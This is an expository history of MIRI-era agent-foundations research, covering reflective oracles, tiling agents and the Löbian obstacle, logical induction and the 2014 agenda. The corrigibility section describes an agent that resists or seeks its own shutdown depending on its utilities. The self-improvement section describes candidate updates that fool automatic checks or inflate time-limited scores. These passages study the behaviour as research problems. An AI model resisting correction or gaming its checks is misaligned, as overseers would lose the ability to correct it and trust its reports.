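The original existence proof gave no way to compute a reflective oracle. In 2016 Jan Leike and colleagues showed that one is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges on the oracle's answers, though there is no way to tell how close the latest guess is. They used it on a problem that the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. Players in a long game can learn to predict one another if each starts by giving some probability to what the others actually do. But a best response to a given set of strategies is often too complicated to belong to that set, and only small sets were known to avoid this. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extended and corrected the 2016 solution. Its set includes every computable strategy and the best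 responses to beliefs about the set. It also contains strategies that become nearly optimal against one another in any computable game, even if the players don't know the rules at the start.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, combined reflective oracles with a different decision rule. Their agents predict their own actions along with everything else, and treat a choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Two copies therefore cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as evidential agents would. The agents don't need to see each other's code. They favour worlds with short descriptions, and a world with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

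The newest use is in prediction alone. Solomonoff induction, AIXI's method of forecasting its observations, can fail to learn that every second bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it if the remaining bits follow no computable pattern. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proved that a version with a reflective oracle does learn this. Its hypotheses can use the predictor's own forecasts, so one of them is that the even bits repeat and the odd bits have the probabilities the predictor gives them. The predictor can therefore do worse than this hypothesis only on the even bits, and the hypothesis's length limits the predictor's total loss on them. If the limit is 100 bits, the predictor can give the correct even bit a probability of one half or less at most 100 times. Rescaling the ordinary method's probabilities also lets it learn exact rules like this one, but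 Kusum's result extends to rules that only set limits on the probability of the next bit.

A version of AIXI with a reflective oracle can include agents like itself among its hypotheses, which the original AIXI could not do in the 2003 clone game. Wyeth and Hutter call it an excellent and perhaps underappreciated model of an agent that is part of its world. In their view, its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how such an agent would treat a chance to improve itself.

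## Tiling agents and the Löbian obstacle, 2013

Christiano's logic let a system describe its own probabilities, but it gave an AI no way to approve a successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had been working on that problem with proofs instead of probabilities, and Barasz and Christiano helped refine the results at workshops in November 2012 and April 2013. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* appeared as a draft in June 2013 and was revised in October. An agent tiles if its rule for acting permits it to build a successor with the same rule and goals, which can then build another, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted to know whether an agent that acts only on proofs can tile.

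### The agent and the obstacle

The agent has a goal G, a set of possible acts, and a proof system T that includes Peano arithmetic (PA). It performs an act *b* only if T proves *b* → G, meaning that if the agent does *b*, then G is achieved. Suppose one possible act is to build a successor that uses the same T, G and rule, and to leave everything else to it. The agent may do this only if T proves that it leads to G.

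1. The successor will do some act *c*. Its code shows that it does *c* only if T proves *c* → G. So if it does *c*, then □(*c* → G).
2. If T proves *c* → G, then *c* → G is true. That is, □(*c* → G) → (*c* → G).
3. The successor does *c*, and *c* → G, so G.

Line 2 has the form □A → A, where A is *c* → G. By Löb's theorem, a consistent T proves this only for acts *c* for which it already proves *c* → G. Because of this limit, called the Löbian obstacle, the parent would have to prove in advance that everything the successor might do, including foolish acts, achieves the goal.

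Suppose the successor must choose one of ten valve settings for a boiler, and the parent can prove that setting 7 bursts it. The parent still can't prove that the successor won't choose 7. The successor would choose 7 if T proved it was safe. T would then be inconsistent, because it also proves that 7 is unsafe, and T can't prove its own consistency.

The difficulty also arises outside arithmetic, because Löb's argument needs only the three facts about the box listed earlier (P1 to P3) and a sentence that refers to itself. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use, become inconsistent once an agent can form such sentences. In a logic of knowledge, for instance, whatever the agent knows is true, which is line 2 again. The paper proposes two replacement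 logics that avoid the problem.

### Two principles

The parent wouldn't need line 2 if it worked out exactly what the successor would do and checked that act itself. But a parent that can do this has little use for a successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore adopted what they called the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued that people can't foresee what a smarter mind will do. The principle is that an agent should be able to approve a successor from general knowledge of how it decides, without foreseeing each of its acts. People do something similar when they plan a trip in outline and leave the details to their later selves. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this kind of trust Vingean reflection, a term that Fallenstein and Soares introduced in 2015.

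An agent could also avoid the obstacle with a special rule that accepts any successor using T, whether or not T proves that the successor will reach G. Yudkowsky's 2004 patch for the Gödel machine was a rule of this kind. The naturalistic principle excludes such rules because a successor is part of the world, so an agent should judge building one by the same standard as any other act.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (December 2013), a mathematical response, explains why delegating to another agent is difficult. You can accept its judgement that one particular act is permissible by trusting that judgement alone, but to let it act for you in general, you have to affirm every such judgement it might ever make. The response suggests that a machine might have to accept limits on which parts of its own code it may rewrite.

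### Chains of weaker systems

The obstacle arises because parent and successor use the same system, so the simplest way around it is to give the successor a weaker one. Let T₀ be ordinary set theory, ZFC. Let T₁ be T₀ plus every axiom of the form "if T₀ proves A, then A", let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁, and so on. A parent using T₇ can prove line 2 for a successor using T₆. But as Fallenstein and Soares note, an agent that starts with T₇ can rewrite itself only seven times before it reaches T₀, where this argument no longer works, and starting with a higher system only delays this.

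Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also gave a chain that never ends, in which the numbers go up instead of down. Each Tₙ is PA plus axioms guaranteeing that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. According to Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, Will Sawin and Fallenstein showed that exactly one sequence of systems fits a definition of this kind, even though defining each system by the next looks circular. If PA could prove that *every* system in the chain contains this guarantee for the next, a version of Löb's argument would make the chain inconsistent. The guarantee in Tₙ therefore applies only if the number *n* does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, no number does. PA can confirm this for any particular *n* by calculation, but it can't prove it for all *n* at once.

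The chain is consistent if ZFC is, but it is not sound. Its members prove things that are false.

### Putting the task off forever

Too much self-trust leads to the procrastination paradox, in which every agent leaves the button for a successor to press. Yudkowsky had described the paradox in a 2013 technical report, and Christiano's logic had the same problem. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, a single agent runs the same code at each step and presses the button unless it can prove that the button will still get pressed if it waits.

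1. Suppose I do nothing now. At the next step, I will either press the button or have a proof that it will get pressed anyway.
2. What I prove is true.
3. Either way the button gets pressed, so I don't need to press it now.

The agent can repeat this argument at every step, so it never presses the button. If there were only a hundred steps, the agent would have to press the button at the last one, and at earlier steps it would be right to rely on doing so. That reasoning fails in an endless series because there is no last step at which the agent must press the button.

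An agent that uses only ZFC can't justify line 2, so it presses the button immediately. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the procrastination paradox, and warn that a good way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

With the endless chain of 2013, the button again never gets pressed. If the agent at step *n* has the system Tₙ and enough time to search, it can prove that the next agent's conclusions are true. It therefore proves that the button will get pressed and leaves the job to the next agent, which does the same. jessicata, writing on LessWrong, presented this as the central tension in the tiling problem. An endless series of AIs that each trust the next would solve the problem, but such a system would prove that someone will press the button when nobody ever does.

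### A sound chain, and how much trust it can carry

At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Christiano and Fallenstein found a chain that proves nothing false, by making each system vouch for less. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, gives Tₙ a single axiom beyond those of PA:

*If n does not code a ZFC proof of a contradiction, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.*

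Assuming that ZFC is consistent, the proof that all these systems are consistent is short.

1. Work inside ZFC and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Then some smallest number *n* codes a contradiction.
2. The condition in Tₙ's axiom is false, so the axiom adds nothing, and Tₙ proves exactly what PA does.
3. Tₙ₋₁ is then equivalent to PA plus "PA is consistent", Tₙ₋₂ to PA plus the consistency of that, and so on down to T₀. ZFC can prove that all of these are consistent.
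4. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", or equivalently "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".
5. Now suppose that T₀ really is inconsistent. ZFC can check the contradiction, so by line 4 it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC is then inconsistent, contrary to the assumption. So T₀ is consistent.
6. T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent. If T₁ were inconsistent, T₀ could prove that too and would contradict itself. So T₁ is consistent, and likewise T₂ and all the rest.

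Since every Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, the added axiom of every Tₙ is true, so the systems are sound.

Consistency is much weaker than general truthfulness, but it is enough for some goals. One example is a goal of the form "at every time *t*, the world has not been destroyed", where a computer could check any given *t*. If such a claim were false, it would have a counterexample that Tₙ₊₁ could verify. A consistent Tₙ₊₁ therefore can't prove a false claim of this form, and Tₙ can prove this. Agents that use these systems can tile indefinitely for such goals. Later systems prove somewhat less than earlier ones, but Fallenstein showed that from some point on they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a system's strength.

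Logicians had already studied some of these questions. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, credit Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay with the theorem that there are infinite chains of sound systems in which each proves the next consistent, but that if a program can list such a chain, PA can't prove that the chain has this property. Albert Visser had built a chain in which each system proves that whatever the next one proves is true, but his systems also prove false statements.

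Pakhomov and Walsh later found that if a program can list a chain of sound systems, the systems can't each prove that the next is right about every claim of the form "there is an *x* such that, for all *y*, …". One such claim is "from some day on, the reactor never overheats". Chains do exist for claims of the form "for every *x* there is a *y*", such as "every request eventually gets an answer". So whether successors can inherit a goal through such a chain depends on the goal's logical form.

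### An unspecified number of steps

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described another method, parametric polymorphism, in which the agent and all its successors keep the same system. The name comes from programming, where it describes code that works for values of any type. Here the agent reasons about a number κ without knowing its value.

A simple version adds the symbol κ to PA, along with an axiom for every statement φ(κ):

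*If κ is greater than 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.*

The T in the axiom is this same enlarged system. T is consistent, even though the axiom resembles the self-trust that Löb's theorem forbids. If κ is interpreted as 0, the new axioms hold trivially, because they apply only when κ is greater than 0, so everything T proves is true when κ is 0. If κ is interpreted as 1, the new axioms mean that whatever T proves is true when κ is 0, which has just been shown. So they hold again, and everything T proves is true when κ is 1. The same step works for 2, 3 and every larger whole number. Löb's theorem does not make T inconsistent, because T can prove its own truthfulness only on the condition that κ is greater than 0, and it can't prove that condition.

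Suppose the agent's goal is that no harm ever occurs. The agent takes action *b* at step *t* only if T proves that, if it does so, no harm occurs at step *t* or in the next κ steps. Suppose also that *b* is building a successor that follows the same rule from step *t* + 1, and that the successor always finds an action its rule permits.

- If κ is 0, only step *t* matters, and the parent can check directly that building the successor does no harm.
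- If κ is greater than 0, the successor will do only an act for which T proves that steps *t* + 1 to *t* + 1 + κ are free of harm. By the new axiom, the claim is true with κ − 1 in place of κ, so steps *t* + 1 to *t* + κ are free of harm. Together with step *t*, that is exactly what the parent's rule requires.

The parent approves the successor without knowing what it will do, so the argument satisfies the Vingean principle. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way. We can see from outside that no harm will ever occur, because T's theorems hold for every value of κ. But the agent knows only that it is safe for κ steps, and it can't prove that κ is greater than 0. The method also doesn't help with a goal like getting the button pressed some day. If κ is 0, the parent has no reason to rely on the successor, so it can't prove that waiting will get the button pressed.

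### A fallback and an untrusted suggester

The rule "act only on a proof" doesn't tell an agent what to do when it finds no proof. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) filled this gap with a fallback policy, which could be as simple as doing nothing. A second component, the suggester, proposes an act together with a proof that the act's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed act only if the proof is valid, so the suggester may be very clever without anyone having to trust it.

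Suppose the agent considers replacing itself with a new agent of the same design. Its system T must then establish three things.

- The act really does install the new agent, and its expected utility is the average of what the new agent will achieve over the observations it might make next, with an allowance for outside interference with its workings.
- The new agent's fallback would do at least as well as the old one's.
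- Whatever the new agent's proof system proves about its options is true.

The Löbian obstacle affects only the last of these claims. If both agents use T, then by Löb's theorem T could prove that claim only if it also proved that every act open to the new agent is at least as good as its fallback, which would make the new fallback the worst possible policy. The argument works if the agents instead use systems from one of the chains.

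Fallenstein and Soares also adapted the sound chain to agents that maximise a sum of future rewards, with later rewards given less and less weight. Comparing two infinite sums then reduces to claims about finite periods, plus a limit on how much the remaining rewards could matter. The chain can handle claims of this form if the rewards, the weights and the sum of the weights are computable fractions. The method assumes that the very distant future hardly matters, which not everyone will accept. jessicata asked whether a wonderful civilisation that died after some finite time, however long, could be almost as good as one that lasted forever.

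A Gödel machine has nearly the same design, with "continue as a Gödel machine" as its fallback. Because of the Löbian obstacle, it can't approve a rewrite that keeps its proof system. It also has trouble meeting Schmidhuber's requirement that a rewrite be strictly better than carrying on. The machine can't prove that its own system is consistent. If the system were inconsistent, the machine would approve any act, and the suggester might happen to propose the best one. The machine therefore can't rule out that carrying on would turn out perfectly, so it can't prove that anything else is better.

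### Probabilities and limited computing

The 2013 paper extended the proof-based agents to deterministic environments that they only partly know, and offered a very crude version for probabilities and expected utility. In his announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky said that the remaining problems were deeper than the Löbian obstacle, and that the paper was written partly to make it possible to state them.

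Probabilistic reasoning isn't monotonic. A high probability can fall when you learn one more fact, whereas a proof stays valid whatever else you learn. In a design with an untrusted suggester, this means the suggester can mislead the agent by choosing which evidence to show it. If only ten of 100 inspection reports on a bridge are favourable, a suggester that shows the agent just those ten can convince it that the bridge is safe. It couldn't do the same with proofs, because leaving out other proofs doesn't make a valid one misleading. So an agent that acts on probabilities can't accept a successor's conclusion merely because some evidence supported it.

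The other problem is limited computing power. A real agent can't maximise expected utility because it can't examine every option. It could instead accept anything good enough, but that rule is too weak, since it permits a poor successor when a much better one is available. Yudkowsky thought that Schmidhuber's rule of swapping one program for a provably better one left too much unspecified. Six years later, according to *Embedded Agency*, the results on Vingean reflection still covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a threshold.

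### Tiling for agents that maximise expected utility

In April 2013, between the workshop and the first draft, Stuart Armstrong pointed out on LessWrong that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that works with probabilities might therefore avoid the obstacle. Armstrong didn't show that any such agent tiles. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport took up this question in *Understanding Trust* (2025), with theorems about updateless decision theory that they present as mathematical sketches.

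They say that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't modify the other given the chance. The two can be the same agent at different times. In their model, some actions are self-modifications, which force the agent to respond to certain other observations in certain ways. Every policy that includes self-modifications has a counterpart without them that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot could rewire its own circuits with a soldering iron, or it could pretend to and then behave exactly as if it had.

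Their result for UDT1.1, which picks a whole policy at once, needs only the assumption that a policy's expected utility depends solely on outward behaviour. Under that assumption, the pretending robot does as well as the soldering one, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying because an agent that has already chosen its response to everything isn't trusting a later self, so the theorem doesn't meet the Vingean principle.

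Dai's first version, UDT1, chooses each response separately and so looks more promising. It also fails to tile in problems like his game with the two numbered copies, where it would gain by turning itself into UDT1.1. One could simply assume such problems away. If a policy is at least as good as the agent's own overall, suppose that each of its acts also looks at least as good when the agent considers it alone. UDT1 then tiles, but Demski and colleagues call this assumption bold and unjustifiable, since it amounts to the agent believing that its decisions are good. Their main theorem replaces it with assumptions about how the agent reasons:

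- Each self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the new response isn't itself a self-modification.
- Forcing a response is worth the same as pretending to force it and giving that response anyway.
- The agent is certain that it follows UDT1, though it needn't know which acts this will lead to.
- The agent is certain that the response which looks best by itself is also the one that belongs to the best combination of two responses.
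- The agent expects "whatever turns out to be the best response" to be worth at least as much as the best specific response.

Under these assumptions, UDT1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent can leave a decision to its later self without knowing how that self will decide, as the Vingean principle requires.

The last assumption is the most demanding. Suppose that your later self will choose one of three doors, worth 5, 8 and 6 by your present estimates. If you haven't worked out which door it will choose, you might value its choice at only 7.5 and prefer to force the second door, which is worth 8. The assumption rules this out. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and admit that it comes close to violating the Vingean principle. The proof also needs probabilities that can refer to themselves, which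 Christiano's logic could supply but no computer can calculate.

A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, lets the agent undervalue its later self's choice by some amount ε. The proof uses the assumption only once, and the error doesn't grow, so no self-modification looks better by more than ε. In the example with the doors, ε is 0.5. The agent still has a reason to interfere unless, as it learns, ε shrinks towards zero at the same rate for every possible self-modification.

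Demski and colleagues also tried to say what a realistic theorem would require. An updateless agent acts on its starting beliefs, but those beliefs are nearly arbitrary if the agent has yet to do most of its mathematics. Their example is a variant of counterfactual mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias and Omega shows you some practice tosses first. Omega asks for $10 if the coin lands heads, and if it lands tails, pays you $100 if you would have paid on heads. If Omega predicts what you would do after the practice tosses you actually saw, you should learn from them and refuse to pay if the chance of heads exceeds 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should ignore them and pay. An agent should treat the results of its own calculations in the same way, using them unless a prediction gives it a reason not to. Demski and colleagues have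 conjectures about how to build such an agent from logical induction, but no theorem.

### Automatic checks on self-improvement

Proof is only one way to vet a successor, but *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proved that every fully automatic check has a related limit. The paper treats agents as arbitrary computer programs and the check, or gate, as a program that always finishes and either accepts or rejects a proposed update. No such gate accepts every true improvement and rejects everything else. For any gate, one can write a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected, so the gate is wrong either way. Adding randomness to the gate or hiding its code doesn't remove the limit. Without the code, an opponent may be unable to write the bad candidate, but the candidate still exists.

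A gate can easily meet either half of the requirement alone, by rejecting every update to avoid bad ones or accepting every update to avoid missing good ones. Moser and colleagues class the Gödel machine as a cautious gate like the first, but more useful. With a sound proof system, it never accepts a bad update, but it misses infinitely many true improvements because a program can list all the provable improvements but not all the true ones.

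The guarantees return if the gate limits how long it runs each candidate and how many it considers, but they then cover only the score within the time limit. Suppose an agent can solve ten tasks, but so slowly that it times out on all of them and scores 0. Each update makes one task fast and breaks another. After five updates, the measured score has risen to 5, while the number of tasks the agent can solve without a time limit has fallen from 10 to 5. The gate approved every update, and no candidate deceived it. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, but Moser and colleagues don't know how quickly it could build up if the program that proposes updates adapts to the schedule of those tests. Their theorems also don't apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person isn't a program that always halts.

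## From workshops to MIRI's first technical agenda

The results on program cooperation, probabilistic truth and tiling agents came largely from workshops that MIRI held between November 2012 and May 2014. Before that, the organisation had put most of its effort into outreach, such as the annual Singularity Summit. In early 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director from 2011 to 2015, and his colleagues decided to concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. But according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the organisation ended that year with five full-time employees, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher.

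### The workshops

The first workshop was an experiment with four people. It went well enough that MIRI planned more, at about $5,000 each. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists the dates and participants.

| Dates | People | Subject | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–18 November 2012 | 4 | Löbian obstacle | Christiano's probabilistic truth predicate |
| 3–24 April 2013 | 12 | Several problems at once | Program cooperation; parametric polymorphism |
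| 8–14 July 2013 | 8 | Logical uncertainty, Löbian obstacle | A limit on learning general laws |
| 7–13 September 2013 | 11 | Decision theory | New test problems; partial formalisation of UDT |
| 23–29 November 2013 (Oxford) | 11 | Self-reference, logical uncertainty | Groundwork for December |
| 14–20 December 2013 | 13 | Löbian obstacle, logic and probability | Seven technical reports |
| 3–11 May 2014 | 9 | Various, for past participants only | A technical report |

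All but one of the workshops took place in Berkeley. The April workshop was meant to show which problems researchers could make progress on and who was good at working on them. Only five of its twelve participants stayed for all three weeks. Of the 35 researchers who took part in workshops during 2013, fifteen had a PhD, three held a faculty post, and almost all were under 30. Muehlhauser wanted more experienced people because they would know more of the related results. Bas Steunebrink, a visitor at the Oxford workshop, came from the institute where Schmidhuber had designed the Gödel machine.

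Participants in the July and December workshops also worked on logical uncertainty. Demski had proposed a way to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. The method builds a random set of mathematical sentences by picking them one at a time, favoring short ones, and keeping each one that is consistent with those already kept. A sentence's probability is its chance of being in the set. The July participants proved that if a method of this general sort raises its probability to one for every true claim of the form "every number has this property", its probability for some true claims of the form "for every *x* there is a *y*" can fall to zero.

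In December Christiano pointed out a different flaw, which Jeremy Hahn of Harvard wrote up. If you know that exactly 90 per cent of the numbers up to 10^100 have some property, and know nothing else about a particular one of them, you should assign a probability of about 0.9 to that number having the property. Demski's method assigns about 0.5 when the number has a short description, as Fallenstein (2014) explained in *Results from MIRI's December workshop*.

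To see why, suppose that exactly one of the statements *a*, *b* and *c* is true, and that *a* is much the shortest. The method will usually settle *a* first, in effect by a coin toss, so *a* gets a probability of about one half and *b* and *c* get about a quarter each. Each should get a third, because the statements differ only in length. In the larger case, the method settles the numbers with short descriptions early, when the 90 per cent rule still allows either answer.

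Most of the other reports in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) concern the chains of proof systems that tiling agents need. Soares wrote up "Fallenstein's monster", which combines such a chain with parametric polymorphism and is so named because its parts fit together badly.

### Open problems and new recruits

MIRI also published descriptions of problems that outsiders could work on, under the title "Open Problems in Friendly AI". The first covered how quickly an AI might improve itself, which Muehlhauser considered a question of strategy. The second was the paper on tiling agents. Muehlhauser counted two other 2013 papers as part of the effort: Alex Altair's comparison of decision theories and the paper on program cooperation.

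The tiling paper had taken about two months of researchers' time, so MIRI tried a less time-consuming way to publish ideas. Yudkowsky posted rough notes to a Facebook group, and Bensinger and others turned them into LessWrong posts. The first post, in December 2013, was about AIXI's inability to represent itself as part of the world.

By the end of the year, 227 people had submitted serious applications for a workshop. MIRI considered 60 of them promising, and 23 came. Muehlhauser had hoped more of these people would go on to work on the problems independently. The complaint he heard most often from the researchers he wanted was that MIRI's work was too informal, or too unclear to be worth the effort to understand.

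The workshops did help MIRI find staff. Fallenstein had attended four of them and contributed to several results. Soares was a programmer at Google with little training in logic. In *The mechanics of my recent productivity*, he describes studying for almost 500 hours between August and December 2013, largely from MIRI's list of recommended textbooks. MIRI invited him to the first two days of the December workshop, with the option to stay if he proved useful, and he stayed. In March 2014, Muehlhauser announced in *One medical expansion of MIRI* that both would join as full-time researchers. Soares became executive director in June 2015.

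### Why mathematics came first

MIRI (2013) explained the change of direction that April. It distinguished mathematics problems, such as the Löbian obstacle, from philosophy problems, such as how to extrapolate human values. Nobody could yet state the philosophy problems precisely. Very few people could do useful philosophical or strategic work on AI risk, and that work relied on assumptions many academics rejected. But a mathematician could work on a clearly stated problem without sharing any of MIRI's worries. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, for example, commented on one draft within hours of its release.

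MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* takes the study of causation as its model. Philosophers argued for centuries about how anyone could learn what causes what. In the 1990s Pearl and others showed mathematically how to infer some causes from observations alone, and engineers then wrote software to do it. Muehlhauser thought that the work on program cooperation had already taken Hofstadter's superrationality most of the way from philosophy to mathematics. He warned, though, that people often lose part of a philosophical problem when they formalise it. For example, some very able thinkers had wrongly called Solomonoff induction a perfect theory of learning.

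In a LessWrong post of June 2013, Muehlhauser defended starting with the tractable pieces of a problem. He used the joke about a drunk who looks for his wallet under a streetlight, where the light is better, instead of where he dropped it. Unlike the drunk, a researcher who solves an easy version of a problem may learn something useful about the hard one. MIRI wanted to know how an AI could keep serving its purpose through repeated self-modification. That question was too vague to work on, so MIRI asked how an agent could tile despite Löb's theorem. Muehlhauser accepted that even a complete answer might leave parts of the original question open.

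Dai was wary of relying on this approach. He had reached updateless decision theory by looking for one idea that would answer many vague questions at once, and he thought philosophers had written dozens of papers on the Sleeping Beauty problem because they treated it in isolation. Another commenter replied that Dai had needed puzzles like this to know what his theory should explain. The commenter did not expect modal agents to be useful for Friendly AI as they stood, but thought they might lead to something deeper.

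Muehlhauser also expected quick results. In *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*, he guessed that progress comes easily on questions that few people have studied and that offer no immediate profit. He couldn't explain why participants in the September workshop had found so many easy ways to make progress in decision theory, which many researchers already study.

Yudkowsky gave a blunter reason in October 2013, at a meeting with Holden Karnofsky and the researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell and later the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which holds the record of the meeting, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*. Yudkowsky said MIRI should work on the problem because civilisation wasn't dealing with it. He had little hope of handing a set of results to some careless project thirty years later, because he thought a safe system had to be designed for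 safety from the beginning. Muehlhauser added that technical problems attracted the people he most wanted to think about strategy.

### The 2014 agenda

MIRI released its first technical agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, on 23 December 2014, nine months after announcing that it had hired them. They asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify goals that are good for people, and how to get the agent to help its programmers correct their inevitable mistakes. MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* collects this paper, under its later title, with six supporting papers, one for each problem area.

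| Problem area | Question | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | How can an agent learn about a world that contains it? | Criticism of AIXI since 2003 |
| Decision theory | What would follow if a program chose something other than what it does choose? | TDT, UDT, the five-and-ten problem, program cooperation |
| Logical uncertainty | How likely is a mathematical claim that nobody has settled? | Dai's mathematical intuition module, Christiano's logic, Demski's method |
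| Vingean reflection | How can an agent trust a successor whose choices it can't foresee? | The 2004 objection to the Gödel machine, tiling agents |
| Error tolerance | How can an agent be made to accept correction? | Little within this group's decision theory |
| Value learning | How can an agent learn what people want? | Yudkowsky's 2004 essay on extrapolating human wishes, Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper |

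Error tolerance was the largest departure. A reflectively stable agent has as much reason to protect its goals when its programmers got them wrong as when they got them right. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong called an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. The encyclopedia article *Nate Soares* quotes a later statement that their paper also introduced the term "AI alignment problem" for what MIRI had called the Friendly AI problem.

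Their main example was an agent with a shutdown button. If the agent expects 10 units of utility from continuing its work and 0 from shutting down, it will try to stop anyone from pressing the button. If its designers raise the value of shutting down to 12, it will try to get the button pressed. Armstrong had suggested adjusting the payoff so that shutting down is always worth exactly what the agent would otherwise have expected, in this case 10. The agent then gains nothing by interfering, but it also gains nothing by keeping the button working or building one into its successor. The four researchers found no design that met all their requirements.

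Value learning was a new part of the technical programme, although MIRI had considered it before. Writing down everything people care about seemed hopeless, so Soares considered training a system on examples. The examples will always leave some cases undecided, and he wanted the system to recognise those cases and ask instead of guessing.

Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that people could start on immediately, that few others were studying, and that were specific to AI safety. They also wanted problems that people couldn't leave to a later AI. A capable AI might do much of the remaining research, but its makers would first have to know they could trust it.

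Much of the agenda concerns agents with unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky had defended this approach in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* in 2013, using the example of chess. Given unlimited time, a program can play perfectly by listing every possible continuation to the end of the game and working backwards from the wins, draws and losses. That program is very different from Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997. But he argued that someone who couldn't describe the first program would be confused about what playing chess involves, and would have no hope of building the second. He conceded that self-modifying AI might not be analogous.

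Chess is a favourable example, since practical programs worked by cutting the full search short. Solomonoff induction is less encouraging, because by 2013 engineers had approximated it only for very limited uses. A MIRI researcher later said, in comments that Open Philanthropy published, that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. He still used logic because he expected any general AI to have to reason about far more consequences than it could work out.

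### Logical induction and the end of the programme

MIRI held six introductory workshops on the agenda's topics over the summer of 2015. Local groups also studied the papers. In February 2015, Eisenstat planned a session on the conditions that a good method for logical uncertainty should satisfy (*Notes for the next MIRIxUW workshop*, 2015). He attended a MIRI workshop that May, and MIRI hired him and Herreshoff two years later (MIRI, 2017). MIRI had already added a second agenda in July 2016, on machine learning, with topics such as limiting how much an AI changes its surroundings.

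The first agenda's greatest success was logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in September 2016. Their algorithm runs an imaginary market in mathematical sentences. A share pays $1 if its sentence turns out to be true, and each day's prices are the algorithm's probabilities. The algorithm sets prices so that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Suppose nine tenths of an endless series of claims are true and no efficient program can predict which. If the price stayed at 50 cents, a trader could make unlimited profits by buying repeatedly, so the price must approach 90 cents. This avoids the kind of error that Hahn had described. The probabilities also become consistent with one another in the limit, and the algorithm learns to estimate its own current probabilities accurately. A program can compute these probabilities,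 which was not true of Christiano's function, but far too slowly for practical use. Logical induction is a theory of belief and doesn't cover how an agent should act.

In autumn 2018 Demski and Garrabrant reorganised the open problems in *Embedded Agency*, which they issued as a paper in 2019. They presented the problems as all following from the fact that a real agent is part of the world it reasons about. Decision theory and world-models kept their own headings, but they grouped trust in successors, corrigibility and value learning under "robust delegation". Another heading covered the risk that parts of an agent develop goals of their own.

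By then MIRI's leaders had put their main hopes in other research, begun in 2017, whose results they kept private by default. Shlegeris described working on it in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. In December 2020 MIRI reported that this research had made limited progress and that its leaders were looking for more promising approaches. In January 2024 it said alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and put policy and public communication ahead of research. It wanted governments to agree to halt development of the most advanced AI. It parted with its agent foundations team later that year. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public. MIRI's governance team planned an eight-week fellowship for early 2026. yams, peterbarnett and colleagues described it as partly a way to find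 full-time staff, much as the workshops had been.

Small groups and individuals now do the research on agent foundations. Demski continued his work on tiling after leaving MIRI, and Wyeth and Hutter study versions of AIXI that are part of the world they reason about. Altair runs a group called Dovetail. Vanessa Kosoy, who attended one of the 2015 workshops, leads another group, CORAL, which develops infra-Bayesianism.

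## Doubts that this work mattered for safe AI, 2010–2014

Long before MIRI published its agenda, readers asked whether this work would help anyone build a safe AI. One early complaint was that there was very little to read.

In the winter of 2009–10 a LessWrong commenter told Yudkowsky that real artists ship their work and that he hadn't shipped any. The commenter called timeless decision theory "vaporware" and wrote that an advance nobody writes down might as well not exist. Yudkowsky replied that his summary had been enough for Dai and a few others to understand the theory. He added that once he had invented something, critics like this would always find a new demand, first for publication in a journal, then for prominent supporters, and then for agreement from the whole field.

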